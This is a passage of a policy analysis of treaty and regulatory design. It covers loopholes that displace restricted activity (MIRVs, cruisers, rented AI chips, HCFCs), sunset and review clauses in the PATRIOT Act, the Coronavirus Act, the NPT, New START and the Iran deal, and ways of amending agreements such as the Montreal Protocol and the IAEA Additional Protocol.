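The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced an interim agreement in May 1972 that froze the number of American and Soviet launchers for long-range ballistic missiles for five years. It did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. The United States was already fitting its missiles with MIRVs, warheads that separate in flight and hit different targets.

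The United States replaced 550 single-warhead missiles with Minuteman IIIs, which carried three warheads each, and so gained 1,100 warheads without adding a launcher. A freeze that stopped a country from building one single-warhead missile but let it add two warheads to an existing missile would have s = 1 and h = 2, counted in warheads. The Soviet Union first tested MIRVs in 1973 and eventually deployed 308 SS-18 missiles with up to ten warheads each.

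MIRVs on land-based missiles were also more dangerous than the same number of warheads on separate missiles. If an attacker needs two warheads to destroy a silo, one ten-warhead missile threatens five enemy missiles. It is also a tempting target, because the other side can destroy ten warheads by hitting one silo. Both sides therefore had more reason to fire first in a crisis.

But most of this growth in warheads was not displacement. The United States tested MIRVs in 1968 and deployed them in 1970, two years before the agreement, mainly to get past Soviet missile defences. The Soviet Union would probably have followed even without a freeze. The freeze gave both governments another reason to add warheads, because they could no longer add launchers.

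The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the total tonnage of battleships that the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy could keep. It also limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but did not limit how many cruisers a navy could build. Most earlier cruisers had been much smaller. The navies began building cruisers up to the size limit, and by 1930 they were in a cruiser race.

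A rough calculation suggests that the treaty was still well worth having. The American plan on which it was based called for the United States, Britain and Japan to scrap 66 battleships and battlecruisers, finished or under construction, totaling almost 1.9 million tons. When the London Naval Treaty of 1930 capped the same three countries' heavy cruisers, the limits totaled 435,200 tons. If all of that tonnage was displaced from battleships, it replaced about 23% of what was scrapped. Many of the scrapped ships were old and would soon have gone anyway, but if only half of their tonnage counts, the share is still only about 46%. Even then, a ton of cruiser would have had to be more than twice as harmful as a ton of battleship to cancel the gain.

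The London treaty also led Japan to build around its limits. The treaty restricted heavy cruisers, which it defined by the size of their guns, so Japan built the large Mogami-class cruisers with fifteen 6.1-inch guns each and replaced those guns with 8-inch ones after the treaty lapsed. The treaty also exempted most warships under 600 tons. Japan crammed heavy weapons into torpedo boats below that limit, and one of them, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm in 1934.

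### Chips rented abroad

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the chips best suited to training AI models. Nvidia, the leading maker, designed weaker versions that fell just below the limits. A revision effective in November 2023 changed the limits and required exporters to notify the government about some chips just under them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Nvidia adapted its chips again. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* estimates that about a million Nvidia chips reached China legally in 2024, mostly the weakened H800 and H20 models. These chips had an h below one for the American government because they were worse than the chips it had banned.

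Chinese developers could also rent the banned chips without importing them. According to TechSpot, the rules let a non-Chinese company buy the chips for a data centre in a country such as Malaysia and sell access to them online. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have treated much of this leasing as an export violation, but the Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before it took full effect. Leasing then became one of the main ways Chinese developers got access to Nvidia's best hardware.

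*中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, a report in the Chinese business magazine Caijing, describes the resulting practice of training models abroad and running them at home. Contracted data-centre capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor rose from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 gigawatts, though Chinese customers account for only part of this.

Estimates of how much activity moved to rented US compute differ enormously. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's leading chip of 2023, and concludes that nobody knows the true figure. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's entire supply, including rented chips, at 1.8 to 4.8 million, which makes the top of the first range implausible. Smuggling adds to the total. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded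 $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Chinese-made chips are a weaker substitute for now. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, so closing the rental route should reduce s considerably.

A rented chip trains a model as well as an owned one, so its h for that purpose is close to one. Over a longer period its h is lower, because the US government can put pressure on a data centre in Johor but cannot recall a chip from Shanghai. It began applying that pressure on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. The rule requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will supply significant computing power to companies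 headquartered in China or certain other countries. Most exports of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, whoever the data centre's customers are, unless the buyer of the chips is American.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 H100 chips, counted across data centres that work as one. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, considers this low enough to cover almost any AI data centre.

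The first effects appeared within days. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Nvidia told partners in Southeast Asia that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026).

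The wording leaves room for activity to move further. It exempts computing for commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers and social media users see. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, runs such systems and also trains large AI models. The same chips can do both jobs, so an operator would have to check what its customer is running. Developers could also spread work over small, unconnected sites, although training a large model that way is difficult.

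### Does haste make displacement worse?

Drafters in a hurry may overlook a substitute that a few more weeks of consultation would have brought to their attention. None of these cases shows that clearly, because the people writing the rules usually knew about the gap:

- In 1921 the American plan for the Washington treaty included limits on cruisers and submarines. France accepted a small battleship quota only on condition that the same ratio did not apply to lighter ships.
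- The SALT negotiators had two and a half years. In 1970 each side proposed a ban on MIRVs that suited itself. The Americans, who had already tested theirs, wanted to stop testing and to send inspectors, while the Soviets wanted to stop production but keep the right to test.
- The G20 leaders asked for proposals on non-bank lending in November 2010, a month before the Basel Committee published its new bank rules.

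The gap in the chip controls lasted four years, under two presidents, so lack of time cannot explain it either. Congress had not clearly given the Commerce Department power over remote access. A bill to grant that power passed the House by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 and went to the Senate.

The 2026 rule came out in a rush. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, and he returned later that month. American authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company, over suspected diversion of chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, a job the Bureau of Industry and Security normally does itself. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US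 curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that they had never seen this happen. The public may comment until 19 January 2027, but only after the rule has taken effect. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centres among the points that companies should challenge. Better consultation might have improved those details, but the main idea was almost two years old.

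Speed can also reduce displacement, because people have less time to prepare for the rule. In early November, Moonshot was reportedly looking for Nvidia chips in European data centres (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) summarises a 12 November Reuters story, based on unnamed sources, that other Chinese firms were considering booking overseas capacity before Washington acted. The government released the rule four days later, which left these firms little time to sign contracts. Existing providers still have 90 days to get a licence. A year of open consultation would have produced a cleaner threshold, but many more firms would have tried to book capacity in the meantime.

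### Leaving a better substitute open

Rule-writers can influence where activity goes. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators, air conditioners and foam and were destroying the ozone layer. It placed no limits on the related HCFCs, and many manufacturers switched to them. The most common, HCFC-22, destroys about 5.5% as much ozone per kilogram as CFC-12, so its h was 0.055. Even if every kilogram of CFC-12 had been replaced by a kilogram of HCFC-22, the rule would have removed about 94% of the damage.

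HCFC-22 is also a strong greenhouse gas, though weaker than CFC-12, so using it was still worse than using neither. But manufacturers accepted limits on CFCs more readily because they had a substitute. A ban on both groups would have lowered h to almost nothing on paper, but far fewer countries would have signed it in 1987.

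## Expiry, sunset and review clauses

Drafters in a crisis rarely know how long the danger will last or where a restricted activity will move. One remedy is to put a date in the text. A sunset clause ends a law or agreement on a fixed date unless somebody renews it. A review clause requires the parties to re-examine the text at a set time. The main difference is that, with a review clause, the text stays in force if governments do nothing.

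| Design | How it works | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Full expiry | The whole text ends on a fixed date | It ends |
| Partial sunset | Some provisions have an end date and the rest are permanent | Only the dated provisions end |
| Renewal vote | Legislators or parties vote at intervals on whether to continue | Depends on the wording |
| Review conference | The parties meet to examine how the text is working | It continues |
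| Withdrawal with notice | One party may leave after a waiting period | It continues |

A government that withdraws from an agreement has to announce it and take the blame, but under full expiry it can leave by declining to renew.

### A time limit as insurance

The main theory of time limits comes from the political scientist Barbara Koremenos. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), she argues that governments may refuse a deal if they fear that events will change what they gain from it, and that a time limit insures them against this.

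Suppose a government expects to gain 2 units of benefit a year from a ten-year agreement if events go well (probability 0.6) and to lose 4 a year if they go badly (0.4). It will find out which after two years. If the agreement binds it for the full ten years, its expected benefit is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4 a year, or −4 in total, so it refuses. If the agreement expires after two years and the government renews it for the other eight only when events have gone well, its expected benefit is 2 × (−0.4) + 0.6 × 8 × 2 = 8.8, so it signs.

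A time limit insures a government against events going badly, but renewal needs the other side's consent. If the chance that events go well rises to 0.9, the government would now sign the ten-year version, which is worth 14 to it. The version with a time limit is worth 17.2 if renewal is certain, but less than 14 if the other side is more than about 22% likely to block it. A time limit is therefore most useful when a government would not sign without one. If the government would have signed anyway, a time limit helps it only when renewal is likely enough to succeed.

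A time limit also leads the parties to renegotiate once they know more. In the model in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2003), they learn from experience how an agreement divides the gains. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, gives the example of the 1962 coffee agreement, which set export quotas to keep prices up. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow. A short agreement let both sides accept quotas they disliked. Governments changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% in the 1962 agreement to 30.8% in the 1983 one.

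Time limits may also help governments in a hurry by making agreements quicker to negotiate. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found, in a random sample, that agreements without a time limit took twice as long to negotiate as those with a time limit and other short-term agreements. This is probably because governments fight harder over terms they will have to live with for longer. Some of the gap may instead arise because governments choose short agreements for matters that were easy to settle.

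### How common the clauses are

Koremenos tested her theory on 234 agreements from 1925 to 2004, chosen at random from those registered with the United Nations. One set of coders judged what problems each agreement faced, and a separate set recorded its design. The coders rated 60% of the agreements as highly uncertain, meaning that a shock could substantially change who gained or that nobody could be sure how the agreement would work in practice. These agreements were more likely than the others to have time limits.

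| Feature | How common |
|---|---|
| Time limit, economic agreements | Over 80% |
| Time limit, environmental agreements | Just over half |
| Time limit, security agreements | About half, lasting five years on average |
| Withdrawal clause | 70% |
| Escape clause, which excuses a party from a duty in hard times | 19% |
| None of these three | 13 agreements, about 6% |

The figures for economic and environmental agreements come from Koremenos's *(Re)discovering the continent*, and those for withdrawal and escape clauses from her *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (2016). The security figures come from her 2005 study, as summarised in Onderco's *Networked Nonproliferation*, a history of how the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) became permanent. Helfer cites a study of 142 treaties in which 60% had an exit clause, usually with six or twelve months' notice. More than half of the security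 agreements had no exit clause.

The counting method probably makes time limits look somewhat more common than they are. Koremenos (2009), in *The Continent of International Law*, explains that an agreement the parties extend counts once, but each renegotiated agreement counts as a new one. A subject that governments renegotiate every few years therefore has more chances of entering the sample than one covered by a single permanent treaty.

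The sample also shows when governments choose time limits, but not whether those limits work. Koremenos argues that governments are less likely to break agreements designed for uncertainty, but her figures describe the texts, not what the parties later did. She is persuasive on the narrower point that an agreement ending on schedule has not necessarily failed. The coffee agreements, for example, ended after prices had stabilised and Latin American economies had diversified.

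### The PATRIOT Act's renewals

Congress rushed the USA PATRIOT Act through after the September 11 attacks and made several of its powers too broad. It set 16 of the act's surveillance provisions to expire on 31 December 2005. Section 213, which allows searches that the owner learns of only later, had no expiry date.

| Expiry date | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2005 | Granted two short extensions, then in March 2006 made 14 provisions permanent and added safeguards to section 215 |
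| 31 December 2009 | Granted three extensions, up to May 2011, without changing the powers |
| 27 May 2011 | Extended the powers for four years without changing them |
| 1 June 2015 | Let the powers lapse for a day, then ended bulk collection of phone records |
| 15 December 2019 | Extended the powers for three months in a spending bill |
| 15 March 2020 | Let the powers lapse |

From 2006 only three powers still had an end date. Section 215 covered business records. Section 206 allowed roving wiretaps, which let investigators be less specific about the phone or place they would tap (Liu, 2021, *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*). The third power, from a 2004 law, covered foreign suspects with no known link to a terrorist group.

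The four extensions between 2009 and 2011 are the clearest example of routine renewal. They prolonged the National Security Agency's bulk collection of phone records, but few legislators understood the programme, so the deadlines were of little use. Before the 2011 vote, the House intelligence committee reportedly did not share the government's classified account of the programme with other members.

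The 2015 deadline worked much better. In July 2013, weeks after Edward Snowden's leak, the House voted 217 to 205 against cutting off money for bulk collection. Opponents then needed a majority in both houses and the president's signature to change anything, but in 2015 the programme's supporters needed a new law because section 215 would otherwise expire. Senate leaders failed to get a plain extension through, and on 2 June Congress passed the USA Freedom Act. The act required the agency to ask phone companies for records matching specific search terms, and it allowed outside lawyers to argue before the surveillance court. A federal appeals court ruling against the programme in May also contributed to the change.

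The old powers lapsed in 2020, when the two houses could not reconcile their renewal bills, but according to the Congressional Research Service (2024), they still apply to investigations that existed before the expiry date.

### The Coronavirus Act's votes

The British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in March 2020, within a week of receiving the bill. Most of the emergency powers were set to expire after two years, though ministers could end them earlier or extend them by six months at a time. Under pressure from MPs, the government added a House of Commons vote every six months on whether the temporary powers should continue. If the Commons voted no, ministers had to end them within 21 days.

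The Commons approved the powers by 330 votes to 24 in September 2020, by 484 to 76 in March 2021, and without a formal vote in October 2021. MPs could only accept or reject the whole package, so rejecting one bad power would also have meant rejecting popular measures such as sick pay from the first day of illness.

One of those powers let police and health officials detain people who might be infectious. Prosecutors reviewed the charges brought under it and found that every one was unlawful, but the power stayed in the Act until late 2021.

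The six-monthly votes also did not cover the public health act of 1984, the main law ministers used to impose lockdowns in England. An MP who objected to lockdowns therefore could not change them by voting against the Coronavirus Act.

Haste probably explains the single vote on everything. Ministers added it during the bill's only day in the Commons, when nobody had an obvious interest in the format, and a few more weeks might have produced separate votes. But ministers had 18 months to offer separate votes and did not, and by then a single vote suited them because they could not realistically lose it.

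Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 expired in March 2022, though ministers extended a few, on courts, inquests and sick pay, for another six months. Britain's 1974 terrorism act is a less encouraging precedent. Parliament passed it as a temporary measure, then repeatedly renewed or replaced it until a permanent law took over in 2000–01.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995

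The NPT, under which most countries renounced nuclear weapons, opened for signature in 1968. Early American and Soviet drafts had no end date. According to Onderco, America's European allies objected because they worried about their security and about being shut out of a new industry. Italy's delegate called a permanent treaty an "iron corset" that might burst. Italy proposed a fixed term that would renew automatically, with an easy exit at the end of each term. The Soviet Union rejected the easy exit, and the two superpowers settled on 25 years. One historian of the talks thinks they chose 25 because the nuclear age was then about that old.

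*The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos's 2016 book, notes that states were still negotiating this clause six years after the talks began, so it was not added in haste. In *Duration and termination*, a chapter in a handbook on treaty practice, Aust warns drafters against leaving such clauses to the end of negotiations, which tends to happen on a crisis timetable.

By 1995 American conventional military support and security guarantees had reassured the Europeans, and they no longer wanted the protection they had asked for. Resistance to making the treaty permanent now came from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries. Some members complained that the nuclear powers had done too little to disarm. They considered several alternatives. Under a "green light" extension, the treaty would run for fixed periods and need a vote to continue each time. Under a "red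 light" extension, it would continue unless a majority voted to stop it. A third option tied extension to progress on disarmament.

The 1995 conference made the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent in May of that year, without a vote. In exchange, the nuclear powers accepted a stronger review process, a list of disarmament goals that included a complete test ban by 1996, and a resolution on the Middle East. The non-nuclear states could use the expiry deadline to win concessions only once. Governments finished the test ban on time, but it is still not in force, and the review conferences of 2005, 2015 and 2022 all ended without an agreed final document. Unlike the expiry deadline, a review conference lets unhappy states complain without threatening the treaty.

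The 1968 clause made it hard for the treaty to lapse by accident. A simple majority could decide for all parties, and it could only extend the treaty permanently or for one or more fixed periods. The treaty became permanent, but a state can still leave on three months' notice, which is shorter than usual, and North Korea used that provision in 2003.

### New START's last day

New START is the best recent test of full expiry, although it was not a hasty crisis agreement. The negotiators took about a year and built on earlier treaties. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and provided for up to 18 on-site inspections a year. It entered into force on 5 February 2011 for ten years, and the parties could extend it once, by up to five years.

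New START nearly expired in 2021. The first Trump administration wanted a broader deal and did not agree to a full extension. Joe Biden became president on 20 January, and the two governments extended the treaty on 3 February, two days before it was due to expire. If the expiry date had been a month earlier, the treaty would probably have lapsed.

New START could not be extended a second time in 2026. Russia had offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did the same. *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (Kommersant, 2026) reports that Washington was not interested and wanted a better agreement that included China. The treaty expired on 5 February. According to *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026), the two sides reportedly had a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked.

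The six months passed without a new agreement. In July a Russian ambassador complained that the United States had confirmed it was ready to put stored warheads back on its missiles and to convert some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons, though he said it was not yet talking about an outright increase (Mamrov (2026), *Гатилов: СНВ-3 не был продлен в феврале из-за позиции Вашингтона*, a report for Russian state television). In September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp (2026), *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik, the American, Russian and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen in November and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks (Blinova (2026), *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*), which falls far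 short of a limit on warheads.

Koremenos's theory predicts that an expiry date will bring the parties back to renegotiate. New START's did not, because each government preferred no treaty to the terms the other was offering. The deadline may also have done less harm than it seems. Inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 while promising to respect the limits. A permanent treaty would not have been safe either. The United States withdrew in 2002 from the 1972 treaty on missile defence and in 2019 from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, neither of which had an end date. Expiry removed a legal limit that both governments said they were still observing, without either having to announce that it was leaving.

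### The Iran deal's dates

The nuclear deal that Iran made with six powers in July 2015 had staggered end dates. The limits on centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, would mostly last ten years. The limits on how far Iran could enrich uranium and how much enriched uranium it could keep would last 15. International inspectors would monitor its centrifuge workshops for 20 years and its uranium mines for 25. The deal had end dates because Iran would not accept permanent restrictions. Haste was not the reason, as the talks had run for about 20 months.

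Critics attacked the Iran nuclear deal's expiry dates from the start, arguing that Iran could wait out the limits and then legally build up its programme. President Trump gave this as one of his reasons for leaving the deal in May 2018, when the main nuclear limits had years to run. Iran began to exceed them in 2019. So the expiry of the limits did not end the deal, but the prospect of it gave opponents an argument.

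The more important date was 18 October 2025, when snapback, the power to restore the old UN sanctions, would end. Under the UN resolution backing the deal, any remaining participant could complain of serious non-compliance. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote.

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran suspended cooperation with inspectors. Britain, France and Germany offered to postpone the October date if Iran readmitted the inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. The two sides did not reach a deal, and on 28 August the three European countries started the 30-day process. Only four of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.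 Iran, Russia and China called their return invalid. Iran then said that an arrangement it had made that month for resuming inspections no longer applied.

Because the power expired in October, the three governments had to choose between using it and losing it at a time when inspectors most needed Iran's cooperation. Without an end date, they could have kept the threat of sanctions without acting on it. But Iran would probably not have accepted a permanent threat in 2015, and ten years was more than earlier agreements had offered.

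### Features that help

Staggered expiry dates let legislators concentrate on the powers that most need attention. In 2006 Congress could make the uncontroversial PATRIOT Act provisions permanent and keep end dates on the disputed ones, whereas British MPs had to vote on sick pay and detention together. Staggering also prevents one failed vote from ending every provision at once. But it creates more deadlines, and the extensions of 2009 to 2011 suggest that legislators tire of them.

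An independent report gives lawmakers evidence to weigh when they vote on renewal. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a US federal agency, reported that it had not found a single case in which the phone-records programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States. That finding undercut the strongest argument for renewal. British ministers had to publish a report every two months on their use of the Coronavirus Act, but they were reporting on themselves. A leak prompted the American report, so to ensure that an independent report is produced, a clause has to require it well before the vote, from somebody with access to secret records.

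Verification should outlast the limits it checks. When New START expired, the duties to exchange data and accept inspections ended along with the caps on warheads, just when each side had more reason to worry about the other. The Iran deal was better designed on paper, with some verification due to continue after the main limits ended. Governments also pay for the comprehensive test ban's monitoring network, even though the treaty is not in force. Parties to an expiring agreement could likewise keep exchanging data for a few years while they argue about the limits.

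### Two clauses for the same measure

Suppose a legislature responds to a laboratory accident by passing an emergency law in a week. The law lets officials inspect any laboratory working with dangerous viruses, and close one without a court order. The drafters are choosing between two clauses.

- **Clause A.** The whole law expires after two years unless the legislature renews it.
- **Clause B.** The power to close laboratories expires after two years unless the legislature renews it, and legislators may amend it when they do. An independent reviewer with full access to the records must publish a report three months before the vote. Inspections continue for five years.

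Suppose that in the third year inspections are worth 1 in any circumstances, and the closure power is worth 3 if the danger continues and −2 if it has passed, because officials will use it badly. Suppose also that under clause A legislators renew an unneeded law half the time, out of habit or caution, while under clause B the report persuades them to drop the closure power once the danger has passed. Under clause A, the unneeded law is worth −1 if they renew it and 0 if they do not, or −0.5 on average.

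| Situation in year three | Probability | Clause A | Clause B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger has passed | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Danger continues, legislators renew | 0.3 | 4 | 4 |
| Danger continues, legislators are deadlocked | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Expected value | | 0.95 | 1.90 |

Clause B is still better, with an expected value of 1.40, even if legislators ignore the report and renew the closure power half the time after the danger has passed. It does better in the deadlock because inspectors keep working, though the country still loses a closure power it needs. A short grace period, in which existing closures stand but officials cannot order new ones, would reduce that loss.

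The result depends on inspections being worth keeping. If their yearly cost exceeds their benefit by 1 once the danger has passed, and legislators reliably let unneeded laws expire, clause A does better, 1.20 to 0.90. Letting them expire would take more discipline than Congress showed when it extended section 215 four times in 18 months.

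## Correcting an agreement after it is signed

An expiry date makes governments review an agreement, but it does not give them an easy way to improve it. A flaw does lasting harm only if nobody corrects it, and governments have four main ways to do so.

| Tool | Who has to agree | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment | The parties adopt it, then each ratifies it at home | Usually only those that ratify |
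| Adjustment by vote | A large majority, using a power in the original text | Every party, including those that voted against |
| Additional protocol | Each state that wants to join | Only those that join |
| Later agreement | The states that negotiate it | Only those that join |

An additional protocol adds new duties to the original treaty, while a later agreement is separate and covers issues the original left out. Amendment is often the slowest method because legislatures can take years to ratify the changes. A few states may also block an amendment at the start, as the nuclear powers did when other states tried to extend the 1963 test ban to all nuclear tests.

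### How the Montreal Protocol grew stricter

In 1985 British scientists reported severe thinning of the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol in about nine months and signed it in September 1987. Developed countries promised to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level, cut it by 20% from 1993 and halve it from 1998. Most developing countries had ten more years.

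These cuts would not have saved the ozone layer. About 1% of the CFC-12 in the air breaks down each year. In the mid-1980s the amount in the air was still growing by about 4% a year, so emissions must have been adding about 5%. Halving emissions would have left 2.5% going in and 1% coming out, so the total would have kept rising. Just holding it steady would have taken a cut of about 80%.

The agreement was weak partly because the negotiators disagreed. The Americans wanted to go much further, while the European Community, whose companies exported CFCs, held out for less. Another reason was that delegates set aside the Antarctic ozone hole because scientists had not yet established its cause. In March 1988, six months after the signing, an international panel led by NASA reported that CFCs were mainly to blame and that ozone had also thinned over the northern hemisphere. Later that month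 DuPont, the largest producer, announced that it would stop making CFCs.

The parties could act on this quickly because the protocol lets them change the size and timing of cuts for any chemical already on its lists. They must try for consensus, but a two-thirds majority can decide if that fails, and no legislature has to ratify the decision. IEA Database's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* quotes the clause that makes these decisions binding on all parties, normally six months after the UN circulates them. According to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996), changes that the parties adopted in Vienna on 7 December 1995 took effect for all parties on 5 August 1996.

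The table shows the limits on developed countries after the main decisions, excluding small exemptions. Halons are chemicals used in fire extinguishers, and methyl bromide is a pesticide.

| Decision | CFCs | Halons | Methyl bromide | HCFCs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Halve from 1998 | Freeze from 1992 | No limit | No limit |
| London, 1990 | End by 2000 | End by 2000 | No limit | No limit |
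| Copenhagen, 1992 | End by 1996 | End by 1994 | Freeze from 1995 | End by 2030 |
| Vienna, 1995 | Unchanged | Unchanged | End by 2010 | Unchanged |
| Montreal, 1997 | Unchanged | Unchanged | End by 2005 | Unchanged |
| Montreal, 2007 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | End by 2020 |

The parties have so far made every adjustment by consensus, but a government that holds out knows the others could outvote it. An adjustment can pass with a two-thirds majority, which in 1987 also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption. That condition protected the biggest users. A 1990 amendment replaced it with separate majorities among developing countries and among the rest.

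Adding a new chemical to the treaty requires an amendment rather than an adjustment. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's permanent staff, the four amendments of the 1990s reached universal ratification only in 2014. Expert panels on science, environmental effects and technology report to the parties at least every four years, so the parties regularly have new evidence when they meet. The International Ozone Commission expects the next scientific assessment at the end of this year (*World Ozone Day 2026*, 2026).

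Funding brought the countries that stood to lose most into the Montreal Protocol. *Checking for Updates* (Laurens, Hollway and Morin, 2023) recounts that China and India at first refused to ratify because the protocol offered developing countries no funding or technology. The two countries held 35% of the world's population and could have undone other countries' cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. The 1990 amendment created a Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' costs of complying, and both had joined within two years. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, of which $335 million is unspent money from earlier years.

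The repairs caused a new problem because manufacturers replaced CFCs and HCFCs with HFCs, which do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. By 2016, HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15% a year. The parties needed seven years of talks to agree on the Kigali Amendment, which will cut HFCs by 80 to 85% in stages. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that 175 of the 198 parties have ratified it and that world consumption peaked in 2023.

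The protocol has phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, but its checks are still imperfect. Instruments detect more HFC-23, one of the most potent greenhouse gases, than governments report emitting. At the Ozone Secretariat's meeting in Kigali in November, the parties asked scientists for more analysis and encouraged governments to share data voluntarily, but could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations.

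### Nuclear inspections after Iraq

NPT members without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards, which are IAEA checks that they are not diverting nuclear material to bombs. Governments negotiated the standard safeguards agreement in 1970 and 1971. In practice, inspectors mostly counted the material a state declared, at the places it declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with Security Council powers found that Iraq, an NPT member, had been running a large secret enrichment programme. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, a research centre where IAEA inspectors had regularly visited other buildings.

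The IAEA's governing board could make some corrections under its existing authority. In 1992 it confirmed that the agency could demand special inspections of undeclared sites, and North Korea refused one a year later. Other measures needed each state's consent, and in May 1997 the board approved a model Additional Protocol for states to sign.

A state with the protocol must report on its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to workshops that make centrifuge parts. It must also admit inspectors to more places, usually on 24 hours' notice, and let them take swabs that can reveal traces of enriched uranium. The IAEA can then work towards concluding that the state has no hidden nuclear material. Without the protocol, the agency normally vouches only for the material the state has declared.

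More than 140 states have an Additional Protocol in force, but states can refuse it, and refusals matter most where suspicion is greatest. Syria has never had one. After Israel destroyed a suspected reactor there in 2007, Syria let inspectors visit the site once and then refused further requests. Iran signed the protocol in 2003 and applied it without ratifying it until 2006, and again from 2016 to 2021. Brazil has refused partly because it thinks the nuclear powers have done too little to disarm. This correction therefore gives law-abiding states a better way to show that they are complying, but a government planning to cheat can refuse it.

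### The Chernobyl conventions

The 1986 notification convention has flaws besides its omission of nuclear weapons. A state must report an accident if the release has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance" to another country. The convention sets no radiation threshold for this, and the state that had the accident judges whether the release qualifies. That state must notify others "forthwith", but the convention sets no deadline in hours. It also provides for no inspection or penalty if the state fails to report.

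Japan told the IAEA about the Fukushima accident within hours in March 2011. But when the plant's operator released thousands of tonnes of mildly contaminated water into the sea that April, South Korea complained that it had not been properly warned. In the autumn of 2017, as in 1986, European countries learned of a radioactive release from their own instruments, when monitoring stations across the continent picked up ruthenium-106. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large reprocessing plant, but Russia denied any release there and no country admitted to one. The amounts that reached Europe were too small to endanger health, so the country responsible could have argued that it had nothing to report.

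The governments that drafted the article in 1986 have had 40 years to add a numerical threshold but have not amended it, while the IAEA has issued guidance on what to report. This suggests that they like having discretion, although a few more weeks of drafting might have produced a threshold.

Both 1986 conventions deal with what happens after an accident. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which governments adopted in 1994, covers prevention at civil nuclear power plants on land. Each party must have a regulator separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power. It must also review the safety of its existing plants and, where practical, shut down those it cannot make safe. Every three years the parties examine one another's reports. The convention has no inspectors and leaves technical standards largely to each country.

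After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety that would have required countries to design new nuclear plants, and upgrade older ones, to prevent long-term contamination of the surrounding land. The United States and Russia were among its opponents. In February 2015 the parties settled for a declaration with no legal force.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

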